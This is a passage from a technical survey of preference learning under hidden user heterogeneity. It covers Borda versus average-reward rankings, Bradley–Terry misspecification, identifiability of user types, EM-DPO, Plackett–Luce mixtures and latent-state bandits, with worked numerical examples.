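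Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated the reward of each answer for Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The rewards come from a choice model fitted to the survey answers, and respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so this example shows how the two rules can differ on realistic data, not how a deployed reward model behaved.

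Gölz and colleagues bound how much average reward the Borda rule can lose. They put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and let a user with reward function u choose x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a larger β means less random choices. The ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward of the Borda winner is at most

[ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) ]².

For β = 1, the limit is about 1.17, so the Borda winner's average is at least 85% of the best possible. For β = 5, the limit is 6.4, which guarantees only 16%. The true worst case may be milder than this formula implies, but it gets worse as choices become less random. For large β, some populations have a ratio of about β. If a learner settles on the Borda winner in such a population, its regret grows in proportion to T.

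### How the choice of pairs changes the answer

The Borda theorem assumes that every pair is equally common in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the fit for any mix of pairs. They prove that minimizing the usual Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimizing

Σ (share of comparisons on the pair) × KL(true win rate, fitted win rate),

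where the sum runs over pairs of responses. For two win rates p and q, the KL divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only if they are equal.

The Bradley–Terry model is correct exactly when each response has a positive score such that the odds of a beating b equal a's score divided by b's. In that case, the learner can make every term zero, and the shares don't matter in the long run. If the model is wrong, some error must remain, and the fit keeps it small on common pairs while leaving larger errors on rare ones.

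Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items. They fitted a small neural network to data from a Bradley–Terry model and to data from an altered version that had the same best-fitting reward function but that no single reward function could match exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points on the first data set and 6.6 on the second. The fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases, so most of the extra error came from the model's form rather than a lack of data.

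For the three responses in the table, a small change in how pairs are sampled can change the ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, each response in a pair is drawn independently, with responses 1 and 2 equally likely. The fitted model ranks response 2 above response 1 when response 3 has a 2% chance of being drawn, but reverses that order when the chance is 4%. This happens even though the users and their rewards stay the same and the data is unlimited.

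An adaptive learner chooses which pairs to compare, so it can change what it is estimating. Suppose the assistant starts by comparing each pair of responses 1,000 times. Ignoring sampling noise, the fit ranks response 1 first and response 3 last. The assistant then drops response 3 and compares only the other two. Once it has compared them about 12,900 times in total, the fit ranks response 2 first. The users haven't changed, but the comparisons with response 3, which made response 1 look better, are now a smaller share of the data.

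Here the switch happens to improve the assistant's choice. If the assistant instead compared every response with response 3, response 1 would win 57.5% of the time and response 2 would win 52.0%. The assistant would then choose response 1 and lose 0.5 per round forever.

In the standard proof, the true weights are the same whichever pairs the learner shows, so the choice of pairs affects only how fast it finds them. When no single reward function fits, the best-fitting one depends on the mix of pairs. The confidence set may then shrink around a best fit that changes as the assistant changes its behavior, and possibly none of these best fits ranks responses by average reward.

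Gölz and colleagues show how severe this can be when a developer limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy. Their example has three responses, a, b and c, and almost all comparisons involve c. A tiny minority of users likes only b. The large majority loves c and slightly likes a. Against c, response b wins slightly more often than a, because the minority's strong preference for b adds more wins than the majority's mild liking for a. The fitted model therefore ranks b above a, although a has a far higher average reward. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the limit keeps the new policy from giving it much more often. That leaves a and b, and the new policy puts nearly all its probability on b. In this family of examples, the factor by which average reward falls grows exponentially with β.

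Arena ranks language models with a single Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues note that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. They prove that for some patterns of pairing models, the top-ranked model's average reward could be lower than another's by an arbitrarily large factor. This is a worst-case result, and they do not show that Arena's actual rankings are distorted.

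A learner can avoid the moving target by estimating a win rate for each pair instead of a reward for each response. With fresh users, the population's win rates are fixed. If the learner's class of preference functions contains them, they meet the assumptions of theorems such as Wu and colleagues' log T bound for general preferences. But regret is then also measured in win rates. In the 30/70 example, always showing B has no regret against the policy that wins the most comparisons, but it still loses 0.5 per round in average reward.

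Whether more data could reveal the user types depends on how many labels each user gives. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from the finding that one comparison per user is not enough to recover the average reward.

### Fitting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The aim is to detect where hidden differences affect the feedback. One version gives response a a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). It predicts that a beats b with probability

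Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values. The learner fits either one by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The spread s(a) represents disagreement between contexts, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

The first test of the method used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option's reward was its number a if a was below 0.8. Otherwise, the reward was either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average reward is a for every option, so option 1 is best on average. But an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of comparisons, while option 1 wins only 55%, so Borda count ranks option 1 lower. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional model correctly predicted a large spread in reward for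 options above 0.8.

A larger test used a public data set of conversations with a chatbot. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on all of them was not given the instruction that applied to each comparison, so the instruction was hidden context. The test then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

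| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distributions | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distributions, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed reward values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed reward values, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

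The cautious score is the 1% quantile of a response's reward distribution, which is low when the response's reward varies widely across contexts. For the distributional model with fixed reward values, using this score cut how often the model preferred the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. Without the cautious score, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did.

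The method also detected the mixture of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in reward that the responses explained. With normal distributions, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

These tests scored reward models on fixed pairs and did not train a chatbot with them. Maximizing the cautious score is also a different goal from maximizing average reward. For example, the cautious score would penalize information about the Pell Grant if users disagreed strongly about it. The model also treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws, although a user's hidden type affects both. A user who wants brevity values the brief answer more and the thorough answer less. The method is therefore better suited to finding responses that users disagree about than to recovering users' hidden types,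 and it has no regret bound.

### Treating disagreement as error

Shi and colleagues instead treat disagreement as error around a single ideal. Their learner acts in K episodes. In each one, it runs its policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources of feedback (such as annotators or automated graders) each say which of the two results is better. The ideal reward function R* implies a probability p*_k that the learner's result in episode k should win. Source m chooses it with probability p_k^m instead. The imperfection budget ω limits the total deviation of every source:

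Σ_k |p_k^m − p*_k| ≤ ω.

The budget must hold no matter which policies the learner runs. The benchmark is the policy most likely to beat the reference policy under R*, and regret is the total amount by which the learner's chance of beating the reference policy falls short of the benchmark's.

Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It fits a reward function to the comparisons by weighted least squares and keeps all functions that come close. An episode gets less weight if plausible reward functions still disagree about it.
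2. It estimates how the environment responds to actions, again with weights.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest plausible chance of beating the reference policy.
4. It keeps a sample of past data for the next fit, favoring the data that could change the fit most.

A biased label does the most harm where the learner has little other evidence, so the weights in the first step reduce its influence there.

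If the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions, and rewards are linear in d known features, regret is of order

d√(K/M) + dω,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from random noise, which shrinks when the learner averages M independent labels. The second is the price of the sources' deviations. An assistant that gives one answer per round fits this case, because it has no environment to learn.

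In longer tasks with an unknown environment, the bound has another term of order √K that does not shrink with M. All M sources judge the same pair of results, so adding sources provides no more evidence about the environment. Shi and colleagues also extend the bound to general reward classes, replacing the number of features with the eluder dimension and covering number.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of max(√(K/M), ω), up to logarithmic factors and with a ceiling of K. The ω term has a short proof. Suppose one of two actions has an ideal chance of beating the reference that is ω/K higher than the other's, and all the sources ignore the results and flip fair coins. Their total deviation is at most ω, which is within the budget, but the labels contain no information about which action is better. Averaged over the two possibilities, the learner picks the wrong action half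 the time, and its regret is ω/2.

Shi and colleagues also consider a learner that pools all labels equally and treats them as unbiased. They give a case in which its regret is at least of order min(ω√K, K). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 5,000 when K = 10,000, M = 100 and ω = 50, compared with 60 for the weighted algorithm. Their proof cites earlier work on bandits with corrupted rewards for its key step.

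The weighted algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true total is higher, the algorithm guarantees only the trivial bound that regret is at most K.

The budget works well for errors that are rare or temporary. If annotators misread their instructions for the first 200 episodes and deviate by 0.3 in each, ω is only 60, however long the learner then runs. With hidden types, the disagreement doesn't fade. A constant deviation of 0.1 over K = 10,000 episodes gives ω = 1,000, while the noise term √(K/M) is only 10 with M = 100 sources. Raising M to 10,000 would reduce the noise term to 1 but leave ω at 1,000. Since ω is 0.1K, the bound grows in proportion to K.

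The loss in the 30/70 example is real, not just the result of a loose bound. Suppose average reward defines the ideal win rate, the reference policy always shows B, and each source's label comes from a new random user in every episode. When the assistant shows A, the ideal win rate is 62.2% and the observed rate is 48.3%. The deviation is 0.14 per episode, or about 1,400 over 10,000 episodes. These labels lead the assistant to show B, which wins 50% of the time against the reference. Its regret is about 0.12 per episode, or roughly 1,200 in total. Weighting cannot correct this because every label on the pair has the same bias.

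If the sources are instead 100 permanent annotators, 30 of one type and 70 of the other, each deviates from the ideal by about 0.35 whenever the assistant shows A. The budget must then be about 3,600, although the pooled labels are no more biased than before. Shi and colleagues leave the case of users with different objectives to future work.

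## What can comparisons reveal about hidden types?

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal it. If two populations produce the same distribution of data but differ in some quantity, that quantity is not identifiable, and no algorithm can recover it, however much data or computing power it has. Comparisons always identify a population's win rates. Whether they also identify its average reward or its hidden types depends on what each user is asked and on what the developer can assume about rewards.

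### Two populations with the same win rate

World 1 is the 30/70 population, in which 30% of users value A over B by 4 and the rest value B over A by 1. In world 2, everyone values B over A by 0.0686. If each user makes one comparison, A wins with probability 0.483 in both worlds.

The best single response is A in world 1, by 0.5 on average, and B in world 2. The learner's log has the same distribution in both worlds, so its expected share of A among the responses it shows must also be the same. Call this share q. If regret averages the losses on the two responses in each comparison, the learner's expected regret against the best single response is

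0.5(1 − q)T in world 1 and 0.0686qT in world 2.

The larger of these is smallest when q is about 0.88, where both are about 0.06T. Every learner therefore has regret of about 600 or more after 10,000 rounds in at least one of the two worlds. This holds even for learners that choose their pairs adaptively or are designed for only these two worlds. The √T guarantees in the standard proof don't contradict this bound, because they assume a single reward function, which excludes world 1.

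Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two responses and two types, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, whatever continuous curve links reward differences to win rates. The curve must bend somewhere because a win rate has to stay between 0 and 1. This bend allows two populations with different average rewards to have the same win rate. The developer can avoid the problem only by knowing more, for example that all reward differences fall where the curve is straight.

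### A second label from the same user

Suppose each user now compares A and B twice, with independent noise each time. The probability that both labels favor A is

0.3 × σ(4)² + 0.7 × σ(−1)² ≈ 0.340 in world 1 and 0.483² ≈ 0.233 in world 2.

In world 1, a user who picks A once is probably in the minority and picks it again 70% of the time. In world 2, the first choice doesn't predict the second. About 280 users with two labels each are enough to tell the worlds apart with an error rate of roughly 2%. The developer only needs to know which labels came from the same person.

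The second label shows that users disagree, but not which response is better on average. In a third population, half the users value A over B by 1.45 and the other half value B over A by 1.69. A again wins 48.3% of comparisons, and both labels favor A with probability 0.340, as in world 1, but B is now better on average by 0.12. A third label distinguishes the two populations, since all three labels favor A with probability 0.298 in world 1 and 0.267 in the new one. With only two types, three labels per user on the same pair always suffice, because there are three unknowns, the share of one type and A's win rate within each type. Each additional type adds two unknowns, its share and its win rate.

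Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels to estimate how much users disagree. If p is the win rate, J the probability that the same user picks A twice, and m the average reward gap, the variance of the gap across users is approximately

(J − p²) / σ′(m)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. They prove that no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can recover this variance from anonymous labels. With paired labels, they train a model to predict J, and then use the variance to correct the predicted win rate for disagreement.

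The correction is approximate, and in world 1 it makes the estimate worse. Even when m has its true value of 0.5, the formula gives a variance of 1.9, while the actual variance is 5.25. An uncorrected fit puts A behind by 0.07, and the corrected fit, starting from equal rewards, puts it behind by 0.12. That is the right answer for the half-and-half population, which produces the same pairs of labels. The correction worked better in a simulation by Shirali and colleagues with three equally common types, two of which wanted responses on opposite sides of what the third wanted. The uncorrected policy favored the middle response, while the corrected policy favored the two outer ones, as the policy that maximizes average reward does.

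Labels from the same user on different pairs can reveal which tastes go together. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and two equally common types. In one population, the types rank the responses A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C. In the other, they rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. For any three of the responses, the mix of rankings is the same in both populations. The populations differ only in whether the users who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which a developer can learn by asking the same user about both pairs.

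### When rewards depend on known features

So far, nothing has connected the reward of one response to the reward of another. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, add such a connection. Each response has a vector x of known features, such as relevance or style, and each user has a vector w of weights, so the user's reward is wᵀx. The weights follow an unknown distribution f across the population. A random user who sees n responses picks the first with probability

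∫ [ exp(wᵀx₁) / Σᵢ exp(wᵀxᵢ) ] f(w) dw.

Econometricians call this model the random-coefficients logit and have used it since 1980, when it appeared in studies of demand for cars. With two responses, it is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. The aim is to recover f, which describes the hidden types and how common each one is.

One binary comparison per user isn't enough to identify hidden types. Suppose half the users have weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, every response wins each comparison with probability 1/2. The same would be true for any other w, or if all users were indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether such disagreement in the labels reflects lasting differences between people or ties hidden by a forced choice.

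This counterexample concerns the distribution of weights, and the average weights are zero in all of these populations. The linear model does make average reward identifiable from single comparisons, provided the developer can show pairs with very similar features. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, with a slope of 1/4, so when two responses differ by a small vector d, the win rate is close to 1/2 + E[w]ᵀd/4, which depends only on the average weights. Suppose A is longer than B, they differ only in length, and the assistant can write two versions that differ half as much. The longer version then wins 52.9% of comparisons in world 1 and 49.1% in world 2. About 2,900 comparisons, each from a different user, would separate the worlds.

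*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion under different assumptions. In its main model, users always pick the response with the higher reward, every user's weight vector has length 1, and the developer can create a pair of responses that differ in any direction in feature space. The developer shows each user a pair that differs in a random direction, then averages the directions that users approve of. Each user's contribution points, on average, along that user's weights, so the overall average is proportional to the population's average weights. The number of users needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required accuracy.

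The assumption that all preference vectors have equal length matters here. Without noise, a user who prefers A to B by 4 makes the same choice as one who prefers it by 1. Fixing the vector length rules out users who care more about everything than others do, so someone who cares little about response length must care more about some other feature. Comparisons in other directions then reveal how strongly the user cares about response length.

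One comparison per user still doesn't reveal the spread of rewards around the average, so a developer who wants to avoid very unequal outcomes needs more information from each user. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user identify the entire distribution of weights. One graded question per user, which asks whether the user prefers one response to another by at least a set margin, also identifies the distribution for almost every margin.

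### Why three options help

Chidambaram and colleagues point to another solution, which is to let each user choose from three responses. Suppose the options are a brief, a medium and a thorough answer, with length features −1, 0 and 1. Half the users have a weight of 2 on length and half have −2. In pairwise comparisons, each answer wins half the time, as it would if all users were indifferent to length. But when these users choose from all three, only 11.7% pick the medium answer, compared with 33.3% of indifferent users.

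The reason is a loss of symmetry. If every alternative to a response has features of zero, the probability of choosing the response is

σ(wᵀx − log(n − 1)).

With two options, the shift log(n − 1) is zero, and the effects of w and −w cancel. With three, the shift is log 2, and they no longer cancel. Near x = 0, the curvature of the choice probability is proportional to

(1/n)(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n),

which is zero for n = 2 and 2/27 for n = 3. This curvature reveals the average of the squared weights, and so how much users differ. Higher derivatives reveal the remaining moments of the distribution, meaning the averages of higher powers of the weights.

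The full theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in 2012. It requires four conditions:

1. Each choice is among at least three responses.
2. The moments of the weight distribution are finite and don't grow too fast, so that they determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.
3. The features of each response can take every value in some region around zero.
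4. Users' weights are independent of the features they see.

Under these conditions, one choice from each of an unlimited number of users identifies f. Each user needs to name only a favorite, not rank the other two. The third condition is hard to meet because real responses do not cover every combination of features. The fourth rules out an assistant that has already adapted to its users, since people who like brevity would then see shorter answers. The theorem therefore applies more readily to a fixed data set with random assignment than to a learner's feedback loop.

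The alternative is to learn about each user separately. If a user's win probabilities are known for enough pairs, their log odds give a system of linear equations in w, which has a unique solution when the feature differences span the feature space. This requires at least as many different pairs as there are features, and more than one answer per pair to estimate each probability. Chidambaram and colleagues note that this becomes impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features.

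### Learning a policy for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the types. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. When the objective is reward minus a KL penalty, the best policy π and the reference policy π_ref satisfy

r(y) = c log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + constant,

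where c is the strength of the penalty. DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

The new version, EM-DPO, assumes a fixed number of types and keeps one policy for each. It alternates between two steps, following the expectation–maximization method for data with a hidden variable:

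1. For each annotator, it calculates a belief, meaning the probability of each type given that annotator's choices. The belief in a type is proportional to how common the type is, multiplied by the probability of each of the choices under that type's policy.
2. It retrains each policy on all the data, weighting each annotator's choices by the belief that the annotator has that type. It also updates the estimate of how common each type is.

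Suppose brief and thorough types are equally common and each picks its favorite style 73% of the time. An annotator who picks the brief answer once is a brief type with probability 0.73, and this rises to 0.95 after three brief choices in a row. The algorithm must start with policies that differ at least slightly, and it can stop at a poor solution. Chidambaram and colleagues initialize it with a simpler clustering method.

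They tested the algorithm with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The first test simulated 1,500 users from four countries, each answering 32 opinion-poll questions with the frequencies found in that country. For each country, they evaluated the learned policy that suited it best. The average reward margin between chosen and rejected answers was 29% to 39% higher than with ordinary DPO across the four countries. But accuracy at predicting choices hardly changed, averaging 73.5% compared with 73.0% for DPO, and was slightly lower for Indonesia and Mexico. The margins are calculated from each policy's own implied rewards, so a higher margin can mean that a policy is more confident without being right more often.

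A second test deliberately created the hard case. Simulated users had one of three personalities, and each made a single choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy." The first two personalities had exactly opposite weights and were equally common, so binary choices contained no information about either. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

| Method | First (30%) | Second, opposite (30%) | Third (40%) |
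|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two options, accuracy for the opposed personalities is close to the 50% expected from guessing, as the theory predicts. Adding a third option raises accuracy for both, but it remains well below the accuracy of training with known types. For the third personality, ordinary DPO is still the most accurate of the first three methods. Part of the gain from the third option might arise because a choice from three options contains more information than a choice from two.

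Knowing the policies for each type isn't enough if the system can't tell a new user's type, so Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy to minimize the largest regret of any type, measured against that type's own best policy. Their method repeatedly gives more weight to the types with the most regret and retrains the policy. Suppose 70% of users want brief answers and 30% want thorough ones, and an answer earns a reward of 1 in the user's preferred style and 0 in the other. Always answering briefly gives the two types regrets of 0 and 1 per round. The min-max solution, ignoring the KL penalty, uses each style half the time. Both types then have a regret of 0.5, while the average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

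In the opinion test, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the learned policies. In the personality test, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets are relative to the policies that EM-DPO learned, so they measure fairness between real groups only if the algorithm found those groups. In the personality test, EM-DPO used four types, although the data came from three.

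### What it takes to optimize average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximize average reward instead. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards does not change that type's choices, but it can change which response has the highest minimum reward across types. They prove, under mild conditions, that a rule for combining the types' rewards for a response ranks responses consistently only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Weighting every user equally gives the average. The result does not cover the min-max regret rule, because that rule also uses the reward of each type's best policy. Regret subtracts a policy's reward from that best reward, so the added constants cancel.

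They then ask whether a method like DPO, which trains the policy directly, can find the best policy for average reward if every type labels every pair. It can, by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose there are K equally common types, and type u values A over B by Δ_u. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors A are

Π_u σ(Δ_u) / Π_u σ(−Δ_u) = exp( Σ_u Δ_u ).

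The log odds are K times the average reward gap, so the unanimous verdicts identify that gap. No such simple relation holds for comparisons where the types disagree.

Collecting unanimous verdicts can require a great deal of data. The 30/70 population is equivalent to ten equally common types, three of which prefer A. A wins 99.3% of the unanimous verdicts, which gives the correct gap of 0.5. But all ten types agree in only about one comparison in 10,300, so the developer needs roughly 100,000 labels for each usable verdict.

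Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss function that finds the right policy with unlimited data must ignore every comparison with a disagreement. The result assumes that there are more than three types, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the trained and reference policies. The developer can use all the data by accepting an approximation, such as the correction based on paired labels. Or the developer can give up direct training, fit a separate reward model for each type, average them, and relabel the comparisons with the result. This second approach is consistent and efficient if the types are known, but it requires training and storing one model per type.

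In a test with an 8-billion-parameter language model, three simulated user types preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO, trained on anonymous labels, agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test comparisons. Training on unanimous verdicts raised this to 71.7%. For separately trained reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Shirali and colleagues obtained the unanimous verdicts by drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test does not measure how much extra labeling collecting such verdicts would require.

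### Rankings of a fixed set of responses

An older literature studies hidden types without assuming known features. Its standard model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A user picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp(r), then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With k types, the data follow a mixture of k such models.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k types is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses, even with unlimited users who each rank all of them. (Swapping the names of the types doesn't count as a difference.) Two types therefore need at least four responses, and the paper proves that four are enough.

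Their construction gives a simple example with three responses. Suppose every user likes B and C equally, so that types differ only in their probability of ranking A first:

| | Larger type | Smaller type |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% of users, A first with probability 0.4 | 30% of users, A first with probability 0.8 |
| Population 2 | 80% of users, A first with probability 0.6 | 20% of users, A first with probability 0.2 |

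In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%, while B is as likely to rank above C as below it. The two populations therefore produce the same distribution of rankings, but A's average reward exceeds B's by 0.83 in the first and 0.74 in the second.

This is consistent with the theorem that a choice from three options is enough. That theorem concerns the random-coefficients model, where the learner observes choices from many sets of three, with features that vary from set to set and rewards that follow the same weights throughout. Here there is only one set of three responses, and nothing links it to any other.

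The limit applies only to some mixtures, so it can be less severe than it looks. Zhao and colleagues also showed that, with m ≥ 6 responses, almost all mixtures of up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types are identifiable. For ten responses, this allows up to 24 types, although exceptions exist from six types onward. An earlier analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Neither result rules out that another set of blocs fits those votes equally well.

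Comparisons can reveal hidden types even when users don't rank every response. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that two types are identifiable from users' ranked top three responses, from ranked top twos combined with pairwise comparisons, or from users' favorites in sets of two, three and four responses. But k types are not identifiable from ranked top-a lists combined with rankings of b responses when a + b is at most 2k − 1.

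Li and colleagues applied these limits to language models. In a simulation with three or four types, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons assigned users to types no better than chance, while one fitted to longer rankings recovered them. When rankings are short, they generate extra responses with the base model and place them below all the responses that users ranked. On two data sets, this and their other changes improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% over simpler models.

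The extra responses provably make the mixture identifiable, given at least k of them with distinct rewards for each type. But the proof applies to rankings in which users could place a generated response anywhere, including first. In practice, the algorithm always ranks generated responses last, without asking users. A check with trained ranking models found that over 81% of them scored below the original responses, so ranking them last is often reasonable. However, this adds no new evidence about what users want, so the gains in accuracy don't show that the method has overcome the limit on identifiability.

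### How much depends on logistic noise?

The negative results hardly depend on the logistic curve. The example with opposite weights works for any curve that treats the two options symmetrically, including one with no noise. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the probit model, in which users' rewards for the responses, including noise, are jointly normal. It proves that, for three or more responses, infinitely many sets of means and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. Correlations matter for personalization because they determine what a user's past choices imply about their future ones.

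Best-of-three choices identify the means and correlations, except for a common shift and scale, which don't affect choices. With n responses, the number of three-response rankings needed to estimate them to within ε grows as n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate. The guarantee also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ordering of three responses. Since γ can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so the theorem shows how the data requirement scales but can't tell a developer how many rankings to collect.

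Under the probit model, the response with the higher average reward always wins most comparisons, because a normal distribution is symmetric around its mean. The reversal in the 30/70 population therefore can't happen, but this depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of tastes, which a single comparison per user can't confirm.

The positive results rely more on the details of the noise. The formula for unanimous verdicts is exact only for the logistic curve, and the benefit of a third option depends on how noise behaves when two options are alike. Suppose each new user chooses between A, B and a copy of B with one word changed. Under the logistic model, users pick A 39.8% of the time in world 1 and 31.8% in world 2, so one choice per user is enough to separate the worlds. This works because the copy has its own independent noise in the model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recall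 the classic objection that, under this model, painting some buses a different color raises the predicted number of bus riders. If users instead treat the two versions of B as a single option, they pick A 48.3% of the time in both worlds, so adding the copy does not help separate them.

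## Why does the proof fail when a type persists while the learner adapts?

Suppose half of all users like only answer A, the other half like only answer B, and each user stays for two rounds. The assistant shows A first, then shows A again if the user is pleased and switches to B otherwise.

Suppose there are 1,000 users. In the first round, everyone gets A, and 500 like it. In the second round, those 500 get A again and still like it, while the other 500 get B and like it. Over both rounds, users liked A in 1,000 of its 1,500 showings, or 67%, and B in all 500 of its showings, even though each answer pleases only 50% of the population. A million users would give the same 67% and 100%, so more data does not remove the bias.

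The assistant served these users well, since everyone was pleased by the second round, but its estimates are wrong. Given the record, whichever answer it shows in the second round has an expected error of +0.5 relative to the true average of 0.5. The errors are therefore not martingale differences. The assistant is like the gambler who draws one coin from a bag of two and keeps betting on the side that has just come up.

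The bias arises only when the user's type persists and the learner adapts. If a new user arrived in every round, the first reaction would reveal nothing about the next user. If the same user stayed but the assistant picked its second answer by flipping a coin, A would please half of the people who saw it. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) shows the two causal paths behind the bias. A user's hidden state affects the first reward, which affects the next action. The same state also carries over and affects the next reward. The action and the reward therefore share a cause that the learner does not observe, which statisticians call confounding.

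Biased estimates can lead to regret that grows in proportion to the number of users. Suppose each user gets two answers, and 60% of users like only A while 40% like only B. Starting with A is best, because only the first answer can miss. But if the assistant always starts with A, its pooled success rates are 75% for A and 100% for B, so B looks like the better start. If it starts each new user on whichever answer has the higher pooled rate, it settles into starting with A for about 76% of users and B for about 24%, because the two rates are equal at that split. It loses 0.2 on each user who starts with B, or about 480 per 10,000 users overall. A confidence bonus would not prevent this loss, because it shrinks as data accumulate while the bias remains.

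A simple fix here is to use first-round ratings, which are unbiased because the assistant chose those answers before it knew anything about the user. When a hidden state keeps changing, there is no comparable set of unbiased ratings to start from.

### Hidden states behind the messages

*A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Li and Stoltz, 2026) proves regret bounds for this harder case. In each round, the learner sees a context x_t, such as the user's latest message, picks an action a_t, and receives a numerical reward. The hidden state h_t takes one of H values and follows a Markov chain, so the next state depends on the past only through the current one. The state also determines how likely each context is, so the states and contexts form a hidden Markov model. The learner knows H but must estimate the transition probabilities and the distribution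 of contexts in each state.

The reward depends directly on the state:

r_t = φ(a_t, x_t)ᵀθ_{h_t} + η_t.

Here φ(a, x) is a vector of d known features, θ_h is a vector of unknown weights for state h, and the noise η_t has mean zero given everything that came before, including the hidden states.

As a running example, suppose a user is either hurried or relaxed and stays in the same state from one round to the next with probability 0.9. A hurried user gives a reward of 1 to a brief answer and 0 to a thorough answer, and a relaxed user does the reverse.

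The learner's belief b_t(h) is the probability of state h given all contexts up to and including round t. Nelson, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2022), in *Linearizing contextual bandits with latent state dynamics*, had studied a model in which rewards depend on this belief instead of the state. Li and Stoltz generalize it to

r_t = Σ_h b_t(h) φ(a_t, x_t)ᵀθ_h + η_t.

The two models look similar but differ in what a rating reveals about the user's state. If the messages so far imply a 70% chance that the user is hurried, a brief answer has an expected reward of 0.7 in both. In the belief-dependent model, the average reward is 0.7 whether or not the user is hurried, so the rating reveals nothing more about the state. In the state-dependent model, the reward is 1 if the user was hurried and 0 if not, so a single rating reveals the state.

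In the belief-dependent model, rewards are linear in the d × H products b_t(h)φ(a, x_t), which can be treated as ordinary features. If the learner knows the beliefs, all three conditions of the standard proof hold and regret is of order √T. If rewards depend on the state itself, this reduction to an ordinary linear bandit fails, and the standard proof no longer works.

### Two records, neither of which works

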